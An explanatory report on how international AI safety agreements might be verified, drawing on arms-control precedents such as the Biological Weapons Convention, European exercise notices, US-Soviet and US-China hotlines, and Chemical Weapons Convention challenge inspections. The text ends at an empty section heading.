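# Verification and on-site inspection in international agreements on AI safety

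## What would an AI agreement have to verify?

An international agreement on AI safety is a commitment among states to limit, disclose or test the development of artificial intelligence that could do serious harm. States that make such commitments usually want a way to check whether the others keep them. People who design verification for AI take most of their methods and nearly all of their vocabulary from arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union used satellites to check the arms treaties they signed in the 1970s and added inspectors in the 1980s. International inspectors also check nuclear plants and chemical factories across the world. These methods are difficult to apply to AI because verifiers want to check computations, and different computations look much alike from outside a building.

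### Evidence, judgement and response

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), lists three purposes for it: detecting violations, deterring them, and letting states that comply show it.

Specialists distinguish collecting evidence from judging it. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* uses "monitoring" only for gathering data and treats verification as a judgement, at the political level, on whether a party complies. Suppose an inspector counts 9,000 AI chips in a building for which the government declared 8,000. The count is evidence, but governments, not inspectors, make the final judgement on whether the extra thousand are a late delivery, a clerical error or a hidden stockpile. Podvig and Woolf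 (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, reviewed disputes between Washington and Moscow and found that compliance assessments almost always depend on judgement, sometimes on political grounds, because data can be ambiguous and treaty language vague.

How to respond to a breach is a separate decision. In the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Verification in all its aspects* (2008), a panel of government experts distinguished inadvertent breaches, which call for advice and practical help, from deliberate ones, which may call for anything from a demand for clarification to action by the UN Security Council. An agreement between the United States and China could not rely on the Council to act, since each country holds a veto. In a treaty between two states, as UNIDIR notes, a party that cannot settle a violation through talks has to take its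 own measures, up to withdrawal.

No treaty can guarantee that every violation will be detected, so its designers have to decide how much confidence is enough. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), a treaty is "effectively verifiable" by the American standard if the United States can be confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. Applying this standard to AI requires working out which violations matter and how long a violator would need to pose a threat.

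### The ladder of provisions

Agreements can differ in how much evidence they provide to their parties. The table lists provisions from weakest to strongest.

| Provision | What it is | Everyday comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | A message from one party to another about a planned activity or an incident, which the receiver may be unable to check | A neighbour's note that builders will start drilling on Monday |
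| Consultation | A procedure in which parties put questions about compliance to each other and discuss the answers, without a right of access | The two neighbours talk about the noise on the doorstep |
| Declaration | A party's formal statement of the sites, equipment or activities that the agreement covers | A tax return |
| National technical means | A state's own satellites, sensors and other intelligence, which it uses to check the agreement from outside | Looking over the fence |
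| Routine inspection | A visit to a declared site under an agreed schedule or quota, with no accusation needed | The yearly safety check of a lift |
| Challenge inspection | A short-notice visit, at the request of a party that suspects a violation, to any site, declared or not | Health officers who open a restaurant's unlisted storeroom after a complaint |

The ranking is rough. National technical means need nobody's consent, but their value depends entirely on how much is visible from outside. Treaties also use the terms loosely, and UNIDIR found no universally agreed definitions of declarations, data exchanges and notifications.

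Two further terms apply across the table. A confidence-building measure, such as a hotline, a data exchange or advance notice, aims to reduce suspicion without limiting what a party may possess or do. Notification and consultation often serve this purpose. Managed access is a set of rules that let the inspected party protect secrets during a visit, for instance by covering equipment that falls outside the treaty, while still showing that it complies.

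In practice, the provisions support one another. Inspectors use declarations to determine where to go and what they should find there. If a routine inspection turns up a discrepancy, that finding and a satellite photograph may together lead to a challenge. UNIDIR argues that a layered system deters better than its parts would separately, because a would-be violator cannot predict which combination of facts will expose it.

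### Chips, data centres and computation

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that computers adjust gradually as they process huge quantities of text, images or other data. A training run is the computation that produces or substantially improves a model. It takes place on AI chips, which are processors built for this sort of arithmetic. Operators install thousands of these chips in data centres, buildings that supply the electricity, cooling and network links they need. The workload of a set of chips is the job it is doing at a given moment, such as training a model or answering users' requests.

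Analysts measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly a single addition or multiplication. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which an agreement requires a run to be declared or approved, or forbids it. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert a stock of them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power.

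The size of a training run is the number of chips multiplied by the rated speed of each chip, the share of that speed it achieves, and the duration of the run. If the threshold were 10^25 FLOP, and chips rated at 10^15 operations a second (close to an H100) achieved 40% of that speed, reaching the threshold would take about 6.9 million chip-hours. Ten thousand chips would reach it in about 29 days, and one thousand in about 290. An inspector who visited every six months could therefore miss the 10,000-chip run entirely, unless the site kept records from which the inspector could reconstruct what the chips had been doing.

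Verification can focus on chips even though the danger lies in what a model can do. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, identify computing hardware, data and algorithms as the three main inputs to AI. States can place verifiable controls on hardware more easily than on data or algorithms, because hardware is a physical asset and anyone with access to the other two can copy them. Hardware is also expensive, and when the paper was written, the largest models took tens of thousands of leading chips and hundreds of millions of dollars to create. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, add that the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor, and they prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres. Nuclear inspections provide a precedent. Inspectors track uranium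 and plutonium largely because obtaining weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a bomb, as Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*.

The parallel with nuclear material has limits. A given amount of plutonium does not become more explosive over time, but better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same amount of computation, so they could build increasingly capable models without crossing a fixed threshold. Developers can also spread one training run over several data centres, so inspectors may have to look at fairly small ones. The best gaming processors also come close to specialised AI chips in power. Scher and Thiergart use the size of a training run as a proxy for risk, as did the EU's AI Act and a 2023 US executive order (since revoked). They expect that agreements may later have to cover how finished models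 are refined and used day to day.

### What the parties might promise

The evidence an inspector needs depends on what the parties have promised. Harack and colleagues set aside promises about intentions, which can't be observed, and promises that anyone can immediately see were kept, such as a promise to publish a model. Most of what states might want from each other on AI safety falls between these extremes.

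A promise to report incidents is the least demanding commitment. The AI incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 is an example. The side that receives a report can question it and compare it with whatever outsiders noticed. But an incident that stays inside a laboratory may leave traces only in the operator's computer logs and the memories of its staff, and a promise to report gives the other side no right to inspect the logs or interview the staff.

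If states promise to declare large training runs, each needs evidence that the declared runs took place as described and that the remaining chips were not used for undeclared ones. Scher and Thiergart call one method "compute accounting". The data centre keeps a register of its chips' activities, and a verifier tests it, for example by repeating part of a declared workload in a facility that both sides trust. The operator then argues that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a hidden run. On the figures above, a site with 20,000 chips has about 175 million chip-hours a year, and a run at the threshold would use 4% of them, so the register would have to account convincingly for more than 96% of the site's chip-hours.

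Verifying a promise to stay below a threshold takes the same evidence but is harder, because inspectors must conclude that no forbidden run happened anywhere. They would have to locate the chips, rule out the facilities that could not support a large run, and check the rest. Scher and Thiergart judge this difficult against a well-resourced state. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful, rating rules on data-centre computation as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. Both forecasts depend on equipment that engineers have yet to build or prove at scale, so they differ less than they seem to. In the meantime, Scher and Thiergart point out, more physical access can often substitute for missing technology, though diplomats would have to negotiate that access.

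When a model is tested before release, the other side must know that it is the one the developer will release, and the developer will not hand over the weights to prove it. A cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the weights, lets the developer show later that two copies are identical without revealing either. Scher and Thiergart describe the science of evaluating models as still in its early stages, so inspectors might be certain that the right model passed and still not know whether it was safe.

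A promise to refrain from certain research is the hardest to check. A dangerous line of work might need only a few people and a modest number of chips, in which case inspectors would learn very little from counting hardware. They would have to rely on code, documents and the researchers themselves. Scher and Thiergart think well of interviews and whistleblower programmes, which have strong precedents and can help check almost any claim. Harack and colleagues doubt that such methods are reliable enough to support an agreement on their own, but see an advantage in how quickly states could set them up. The panel of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs found more generally that violations may be impossible to detect or to confirm as illicit for some activities, including the development of items with both peaceful and military uses. A research ban would therefore depend mostly on scientists'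 willingness to talk.

### Are the declarations correct, and are they complete?

An inspector needs to establish whether a state's declaration is true and whether it leaves anything out. Nuclear inspectors call these correctness and completeness. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. For two decades its inspectors concentrated on declared material at declared facilities. In 1991 they uncovered a clandestine weapons programme in Iraq, which had been under inspection throughout. The agency's governing board concluded that inspectors had the authority to look for undeclared material and should have been using it. Baker finds that the old system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, while its strongest successor has no known major failure. That record is encouraging, but it covers only a few known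 attempts at serious cheating, and a perfectly hidden programme would not appear in it.

Inspectors can check that a declaration is correct by measuring something in a known place. To check that it is complete, they have to look for anything undeclared everywhere else, and the IAEA has acknowledged that it cannot do this effectively without a high level of cooperation from the state. *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, in Nuclear Engineering International, reports the agency's results for 137 states that had both a full inspection agreement and an additional protocol, which provides wider access to information and places. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of them. For 61 it could confirm this only for declared material, because it was still searching for anything undeclared.

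For AI, a declaration is correct if the building holds the stated chips and they ran the stated workloads. It is complete if the state has no relevant chips elsewhere. On the earlier figures, a thousand hidden chips would be enough to reach the threshold within a year. Chips do not give off radiation as nuclear material does, but they come from a small number of factories, so a verifier could compare the number made with the number declared. Tagging chips would also help. UNIDIR describes treaties under which every permitted item carries a unique tag and any item without one is a violation, wherever it turns up, so an inspector need not count the whole stock. Tags would work best for chips that leave the factory after an agreement begins, since someone would first have to find the chips already in circulation.

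### Can states trust what they cannot inspect?

Most people who work on AI verification think that notification and consultation are not enough. Harack and colleagues compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by breaking the deal whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both kept it. They argue that an agreement is unlikely to change what states do if nobody can detect a breach. Baker explains that weak verification is itself dangerous because states have less reason to fear exposure and more reason to cheat first in case the other side is already cheating, and are harder to stop if they do cheat.

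There is a reasonable case that an agreement can be useful even without confident verification. UNIDIR observes that advance notice of an ambiguous activity can prevent needless alarm, and the panel of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs accepted that states might go ahead with an agreement by other means where they could not verify it with confidence. Podvig and Woolf credit the consultative bodies of the US-Soviet and US-Russian treaties with settling numerous technical issues, and conclude that resolving serious disputes often depended more on political commitment than on technique. They also note that relations between the superpowers improved before the treaties of 1987 and 1991, both of which provided for on-site inspectors. This suggests that inspection is at least partly a product of trust.

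Whether governments can rely on each other's assurances depends largely on why they distrust each other. If both would rather comply and each merely fears that the other will not, an honest message may reassure them, and a lie would harm the sender when it came out. If one stands to gain a great deal from a secret training run, the other has little reason to believe its assurances. In the historical examples of trust without inspectors, governments also had other reasons for confidence. Washington and Moscow could use satellites to check what the other side told them in consultations. The naval treaties of the early twentieth century managed without inspectors because, as Harack and colleagues point out, governments thought it impossible to hide a naval build-up. Satellites can photograph a data centre but cannot show what its chips are computing, so a government told of a rival's training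 run has much less evidence of its own to check the message against.

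## What have notification and consultation achieved in arms control?

Governments have notified and consulted one another about weapons for more than sixty years, often without inspectors to check the information. They have done so under a worldwide ban on biological weapons, through notices of military exercises in Europe, and over emergency channels that the United States set up first with the Soviet Union and later with China. Of these cases, only the parties to the European arrangement later added inspections.

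### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. Its parties promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. It has 189 member states, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). The convention has no inspectors and, unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, no international organisation to carry it out. The support unit is a secretariat with four staff.

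A party that suspects another of a violation has two options. Under Article V, the parties must consult one another to solve any problem, either directly or through a meeting of members. Under Article VI, a party can complain to the UN Security Council, and all parties must cooperate with any investigation the Council opens.

The Soviet Union was an original sponsor of the Biological Weapons Convention, but it was enlarging its own biological weapons programme within about two years of signing. It hid much of the work in Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes and factories, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals, and killed at least 66 people. The United States asked for an explanation in March 1980. Soviet officials replied that the victims had eaten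 tainted meat, and Soviet doctors were still giving American audiences this account in 1988. The United States never took the case to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could have vetoed an investigation.

The convention played little part in exposing the Soviet account as false. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. American and British officials confronted the Soviet leadership with his account and obtained visits to four institutes in January 1991. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Two years later a team under the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Russia agreed with the United States and Britain to hold further visits, but it never opened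 its military laboratories, and the visits lapsed in the mid-1990s.

Governments have since used both articles, but neither dispute was settled. In 1997 Cuba used Article V to accuse the United States of dropping crop-eating insects from an aircraft. The parties met, heard both sides and could not reach a definite conclusion. In 2022 Russia alleged that the United States was running military biological work in Ukraine. When consultations ended without agreement, Russia lodged the first complaint under Article VI. Russia and China voted in the Security Council for an investigation, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. No outside body examined the site or the evidence in either case, so each government could go on claiming that it was right.

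### Annual returns that few officials read

In 1986 the parties added a confidence-building measure, an annual return in which each state describes its high-security laboratories, biological defence research, vaccine plants and unusual disease outbreaks. Since 1991 the returns have also covered past weapons programmes. The parties made a political commitment to file them, but in practice filing is voluntary and states that don't file face no penalty.

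Participation has grown, according to figures the head of the support unit gave delegates in August 2025 (United Nations, *The Sixth Session of the Working Group*, 2025, automatic transcript). The unit received 113 returns in 2024, a record at the time. The number of parties that had never filed fell from 62 in 2020 to 35, and 63 states had filed in each of the previous six years. About 65% of the states filing in 2025 had made their returns available only to other governments.

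Far fewer officials seem to read the returns than write them. The support unit polled about 60 people at a workshop for the national officials who handle convention business. Only 7% said they regularly looked at other states' returns, while 59% said they rarely or never did. The sample was small and the unit did not claim it was representative, but these are the officials one would most expect to read the returns. The head of the unit told delegates that the returns are "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification". CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), a report by the observer Richard Guthrie, adds that diplomats broadly agree this is because the returns lack the detail needed to judge compliance.

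The Soviet Union filed returns from the first round in 1987, while Biopreparat was operating. In its 1992 return, Russia acknowledged an offensive programme that had lasted until March of that year, but only after a new government had decided to disclose it.

The returns still have some value. To complete one, a government must find out which laboratories on its territory do relevant work, and Guthrie notes that this gets ministries talking that otherwise would not. In CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), he also argues that biological weapons never spread as widely as commentators feared, and credits the convention with a major part in this. The ban may well have strengthened a taboo, but it did not restrain the largest programme. Many states also had little military use for such weapons in the first place, so the small number of known programmes does not measure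 how much the treaty contributed.

### The attempt to add inspectors

In 1991, with the Soviet programme partly exposed, the parties asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, whether verification was scientifically and technically possible. VEREX studied 21 measures in 1992 and 1993. Some needed no access, such as satellite surveillance and reviews of scientific publications. Others took place on site, such as interviews, sampling and continuous monitoring. For each measure, the experts asked how much information it would produce, whether it could distinguish banned from permitted work, how much money it would cost, and what secrets would be lost. They found that no measure would be enough alone, but that combinations could increase confidence in compliance.

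A conference in 1994 set up a negotiating group to turn these findings into a legally binding protocol. By the spring of 2001 its chairman had a complete draft, with compulsory declarations, visits to declared sites, investigations of suspected breaches and an organisation to run them. More than fifty states had endorsed the approach when the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American negotiators argued that it would not help them catch violators, because legitimate biology looks so much like weapons work, and that it would expose biodefence and commercial secrets. Supporters replied that a violator would at least have had to make more detailed false declarations and risk a visit. The talks stopped, and the parties did not seriously take up verification again for two decades.

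The states parties returned to the issue in 2022, when they created a working group to strengthen the convention. The group decides by consensus, so one delegation can block the result. It had hoped to finish by the end of 2025, but its December session ended without a final report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). The annual meeting that followed was scheduled for three days but lasted one, after procedural objections from Russia, according to Guthrie in CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025).

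By the end of August 2026, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the draft text, including almost all of the passages on what verification talks should cover. That figure overstates how close they are to a deal, because delegations can withdraw their consent to every paragraph if the whole report fails. CBW Events also reports that the United States questioned the words "legally binding" in the verification section, and that Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions. The group has one more session, from 7 to 11 December 2026, before it reports to a review conference in 2027.

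Even if all parties agreed to the text, there would still be no inspectors. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), an earlier version of the text, recommends a second working group to consider on-site measures and compulsory declarations. That group would report to the review conference after next, which CBW Events expects in 2032. Parties that began with consultation in 1975 would then be deciding whether to add verification 57 years later.

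### Military exercises in Europe

During the Cold War, armies in Europe often held exercises that looked like preparations for an invasion. The 35 states that signed the Helsinki Final Act in 1975, including the United States, the Soviet Union and nearly all of Europe, agreed to announce large exercises in advance. The commitment was political rather than legal, and in the Soviet Union it covered only a strip 250 kilometres deep along the western borders. States holding exercises could choose whether to invite foreign observers.

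Governments mostly sent the notices, but the arrangement was weakest during the tensest periods. In September 1981, while the Solidarity movement was challenging communist rule in Poland, the Soviet Union assembled about 100,000 troops nearby for an exercise called Zapad-81. It announced the exercise but left out the number of troops, which the Final Act required it to give. The United States protested but had no right to send observers.

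The Stockholm Document of 1986 lowered the threshold for notifying exercises, doubled the notice period and extended the area to the Ural Mountains. States also had to publish a calendar of the coming year's exercises and announce the largest ones up to two years ahead. Any participant that doubted another's compliance could demand an inspection, and the other state could not refuse. It had to reply within 24 hours and admit up to four inspectors within 36 hours of the request. The inspectors could then spend 48 hours inspecting the area from the ground, the air or both. The host could keep them out of restricted sites, but not out of the exercise area as a whole. American officers carried out the first inspection, near Minsk, in August 1987.

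The Vienna Document of 1990 added a yearly exchange of data on forces and budgets, and visits to check the data. It also let states question unusual troop movements and required an answer within 48 hours. A revision in 1992 lowered the thresholds again.

| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | Vienna, from 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercises that states must announce | More than 25,000 troops | At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | At least 9,000 troops or 250 tanks |
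| Notice | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days |
| Foreign observers | If the host chooses | Compulsory from 17,000 troops | Compulsory from 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Inspections a state must accept | None | Up to three a year | Up to three a year |
| Visits to check data on forces | None | None | One a year for every 60 units, up to 15 |

Each modest step in the table may have helped build trust for the next. By 1986 the governments had a standing conference, a shared definition of a major exercise and a decade of practice with notices. In 1983, two years before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, the Soviet Union had also accepted in principle that new measures should come with "adequate forms of verification".

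But Soviet negotiators kept refusing to admit inspectors, whom they regarded as licensed spies. They gave way in August 1986, when Gorbachev sent the chief of the general staff, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, to Stockholm to announce the change. The following year the same leadership accepted inspectors at its missile bases under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, although exercise notices had not prepared the way for inspections in that field. Gorbachev agreed to inspections within eighteen months of taking office, after ten years of notices under Leonid Brezhnev and his successors had produced none. Most likely, the change of leadership brought about the inspections and the Helsinki notices provided an existing procedure to which they could be added.

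Later exercises also show how governments work around a threshold. Exercises called without warning to the troops involved are exempt from the 42 days' notice, and Russia held many of them after 2013. In 2017 Russia and Belarus announced 12,700 troops for another Zapad exercise, 300 fewer than would have made observers compulsory. NATO governments believed the true figure was several times higher. On 11 February 2022 Ukraine used the Vienna procedure to ask Russia about the forces on its border. Russia did not answer within the 48 hours allowed, and invaded on 24 February. Satellite photographs had already shown the build-up, so the main effect of Ukraine's request was to put Russia's refusal to explain it on record.

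### Emergency channels between Washington and Moscow

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's main letters. The two governments agreed on a direct link in June 1963, though the agreement did not oblige either leader to use it. The "hotline" was a pair of teleprinter circuits rather than a telephone, because written messages gave each side time to translate and think.

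The hotline between Washington and Moscow had its first serious test in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when the two governments exchanged about twenty messages. After Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, President Johnson sent carrier aircraft towards it and used the hotline to tell Moscow that they were going to help the crew. The Soviet navy was watching the American fleet and might otherwise have concluded that the United States was joining the war. The message was true, both governments wanted to avoid a clash, and Soviet ships could see where the aircraft went.

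The same circuits could carry falsehoods. When President Carter protested over the hotline about the invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the Soviet troops. Those troops had just killed the Afghan president. Carter could tell the answer was false because the facts were already public.

In the 1960s, individual American and Soviet captains caused problems at sea by shadowing each other's warships closely, aiming guns at them and sometimes colliding with them. In the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement, the two navies promised to keep clear of each other's formations, not to simulate attacks, and to signal their intentions when manoeuvring close by. They also agreed to warn ships and aircraft, normally three to five days ahead, of exercises that might endanger them. Officers from both navies met privately each year to review incidents,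 and could compare films and logs there.

Dangerous encounters became less frequent after the 1972 agreement, and the meetings continued with few interruptions through the worst years of the 1980s. Relations were already improving in 1972, so the agreement does not explain all of the decline. But its design suited the problem, because a captain can see at once whether the other ship is pointing its guns at him, and neither navy gained much from an accidental collision. The agreement did not help when a government wanted a collision. In February 1988, two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea because the Soviet government rejected the American claim to a right of passage through Soviet waters.

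An unannounced missile test can look on radar like the start of an attack. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other of launches that would travel beyond their own territory towards the other. A 1988 agreement requires at least 24 hours' notice of every long-range ballistic missile test, including the launch area and the area where the missile will come down. Both sides have satellites or radar that detect launches, so they would soon discover a false notice.

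An accurate notification is useless if it doesn't reach the people who need it. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket to study the northern lights. It had told Russia in advance, but the message never reached the radar crews, who reported a possible missile from a submarine. Yeltsin's aides activated the case from which he could authorise a nuclear strike, and stood down only as the rocket's path took it away from Russia.

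These notices have outlasted some of the treaties that provided for inspections. Inspections under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, stopped in 2020, and Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023. Russia said it would still send launch notices under the 1988 agreement. Notices are easy to send and reveal few secrets, and the sender benefits when the receiver does not mistake a test for an attack.

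### Unanswered calls between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China set up similar channels with worse results. Their January 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement provided for annual talks and working groups on safety at sea and in the air. Unlike the 1972 US-Soviet agreement, it contained no rules for captains and pilots. The two presidents got a direct telephone line the same year, and the defence ministries got one in 2008.

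In several crises, Chinese officials did not answer American calls. When American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, in what Washington called a mistake, President Jiang Zemin took a week to accept President Clinton's call. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, tried for about twelve hours to reach a Chinese official who would discuss the collision. China held the 24 crew members for eleven days. The maritime agreement had been in force for three years, but in this case it mainly gave the two militaries a forum for discussing the collision months later.

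In November 2014 the United States and China filled part of the gap with memoranda on notifying each other of major military activities and on conduct when ships meet. They added rules for aircraft in 2015, but these did not stop dangerous flying. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to the autumn of 2023, more than in the previous decade. This is one side's count, and Beijing blamed the American surveillance flights.

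Beijing has also withheld these channels during disputes. It cancelled the maritime talks and other military meetings in August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to restore the contacts in November 2023, and the maritime talks resumed in April 2024.

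Part of the explanation is that a Chinese officer who answers the telephone in a crisis may have no authority to say anything until the party leadership has met. Another part is that Washington wants its patrols near China's coast to be safe, while Beijing wants them to end. Chinese strategists worry that safety rules would make it easier for the Americans to keep coming, so Beijing can benefit from some danger and from staying silent. The Soviet navy had less reason to think this way, because by 1972 it was sending its own ships across the world and needed the same protection.

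China does give notice when a misunderstanding would hurt it too. In September 2024, it told the United States and several other governments before firing a long-range missile into the Pacific for the first time in decades. The Pentagon welcomed the warning, which China gave even though the two countries have no launch notification agreement like the 1988 US-Soviet one.

### Preventing accidents and exposing deception

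In these cases, messages worked well when both governments wanted to avoid the same accident and the receiver could soon see whether the message was true. The aircraft flying to the *Liberty*, warships at close quarters and announced missile tests all met both conditions. The AI incident channel of 2026 is closest to these in purpose, but an incident inside a laboratory is much harder to see from outside than a missile launch. Even a channel for averting accidents needs someone at the other end with the authority to reply.

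Notification and consultation did not expose a government that had decided to deceive. The Soviet Union answered the American question about Sverdlovsk, filed its annual returns and continued its biological weapons programme. Fear of being caught did not prevent the lie, which lasted for twelve years after the first American question and came out only after the Soviet Union had ceased to exist. A defector and a new government revealed the programme.

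A government can still learn something from an evasive reply or from silence, as Ukraine did in 2022, if it has its own evidence. Zapad-81 and the Ukrainian request both concerned troops that satellites could photograph. Biopreparat did its forbidden work inside buildings with a plausible civilian purpose, and consultation gave other governments no way to get inside.

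## How does a challenge inspection work, and how often has it been used?

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, gives its members the right to demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The biological convention has no such provision. Inspectors work for the Hague-based Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has a Director-General and an Executive Council of 41 member states.

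The United States and the Soviet Union both changed their positions on this right during the negotiations. In 1984 the United States proposed short-notice inspections that no state could refuse, and many diplomats expected the Soviet Union to reject them. The Soviet Union accepted the principle in 1987. American officials then had to consider what foreign inspectors might see at American military sites, and by 1991 the United States was asking for weaker rules. The final text relies on managed access to reconcile the accusing state's right to send inspectors with the inspected state's right to keep secrets.

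### From the request to the fence

A government starts a challenge inspection under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention (*Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*) by sending a request to the Council and the Director-General at the same time. The request names the suspected state, the airport or port where the inspectors will arrive, the type and size of the site, the suspected breach, and the information behind the suspicion. The government can withhold the exact location until shortly before the inspectors land. The treaty encourages the government to consult the suspected state first but does not require it, and consulting could warn a violator.

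The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and can do so only if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Blocking it takes the votes of three-quarters of all members, or 31 of 41. The accuser and the accused cannot vote, which in effect counts in favour of the inspection. The inspection therefore proceeds if at least eleven members vote for it, abstain or are absent. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) reports on a workshop where 28 experts worked through a hypothetical case. They thought a blocking vote extremely unlikely, partly because many delegates lived in Brussels and might not reach The Hague in time.

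The rest of the timetable comes from Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. The suspected state must receive the request, including the location, at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country. It will probably hear of the request earlier, since all the Council's members have had a copy.

Suppose inspectors land at noon on a Wednesday, and the host delays opening an undeclared site for as long as the treaty allows. The host must have been told the location by midnight on Tuesday. By midnight on Wednesday, it must start recording the vehicles that leave the site. By noon on Thursday, it must either accept the boundary that the accuser has drawn around the site or propose another, and by midnight on Thursday it must bring the inspectors to the boundary. If the two sides still disagree about the boundary,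 they can negotiate there for another 72 hours, after which the host's version stands. The host must let the inspectors in by midnight on Sunday, 108 hours after they landed, so it has at least five days to prepare after learning the location.

The host's boundary must enclose the whole area the accuser named, but it can be larger. A larger boundary keeps the inspectors further from sensitive buildings while they wait, and it gives the host more places to hide things. At a declared facility, the inspectors must reach the boundary within 24 hours, and at most declared facilities they can enter after a briefing of up to three hours. The long delays therefore apply at undeclared sites, where a challenge is most likely to be needed.

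Outside the fence, inspectors may photograph and log traffic at the exits, search departing lorries subject to managed access, and take samples of air, soil and waste water in a 50-metre strip around the boundary. They may not search people or private cars. During one trial inspection at a chemical plant, dozens of vehicles left at once when the shift changed, so the inspectors concentrated on tankers and on lorries carrying drums. An employee could have driven away with the plant's records, because private cars were exempt from search. Some chemical residues are harder to remove than paper, so a five-day delay does less damage in a chemical inspection than it would in an AI version of the procedure, where the evidence might be files that someone could delete in seconds.

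### Managed access and the 84-hour limit

The inspection may last up to 84 consecutive hours, unless the host agrees to extend it. The accusing state may propose an observer to accompany the team, and the host can refuse, but the final report will record the refusal. The team includes no citizens of either state.

The inspectors and the host negotiate how much the team will see. The host may remove papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit the analysis of samples to whether they contain chemicals on the treaty's lists. It may also admit only one inspector to a very sensitive room, or let the team choose a random share of the buildings to enter. When the host withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the hidden object is unrelated to the suspected violation, for instance by lifting part of a cover or letting inspectors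 look in from a doorway. The treaty forbids the host to use these rights to conceal a violation, but the inspectors cannot force their way in. If talks fail, they can only report how much access they had.

British officials rehearsed challenge inspections at their own government sites and concluded that no building was too sensitive for some form of access. This is the strongest evidence that managed access can work, though the hosts in those trials were not hiding chemical weapons. Tucker found that the workshop's experts were more doubtful. They noted that managed access offers inspectors few benefits, and that inspectors tend to grow suspicious when a host asks for a lot of it.

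In the workshop's imaginary case, the host let inspectors enter five of a laboratory's 15 rooms, chosen at random. If one room contained the forbidden work, they had a one in three chance of entering it. If three rooms did, their chance of entering at least one was about 74%. Random selection therefore suits a row of identical storage bunkers better than a laboratory where a single room may matter. Some of the experts would have preferred to let the inspectors walk through the whole building with the doors open and then choose five rooms themselves.

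Time also limits the chemical analysis. The OPCW's staff estimated that a team could collect and analyse only five to seven samples on site, and the laboratory equipment takes four to six hours to set up. To protect trade secrets, the host can insist on software that hides part of each result. At its strictest setting, the software shows only whether it has found one of the most dangerous listed chemicals, not which one, and it does not reveal new agents that are missing from the lists. The organisation also did not recruit specialists in examining computers at the time. That was a modest gap at a chemical plant, but at a data centre the computers that a host is allowed to log off would themselves be under suspicion.

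The team sends a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to its base and shows the host a draft of the final report within 20 days of the inspection. The host may ask the team to remove confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons. The final report, due within 30 days of the inspection, sets out the facts and describes how far the host cooperated. The Council then considers whether a violation occurred and whether the accuser abused the right to request an inspection. These decisions need two-thirds of all members, or 28 votes, so 14 members can block one. An accused state's allies can therefore block the Council's response far more easily than they can block the inspection.

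### Why has no government asked?

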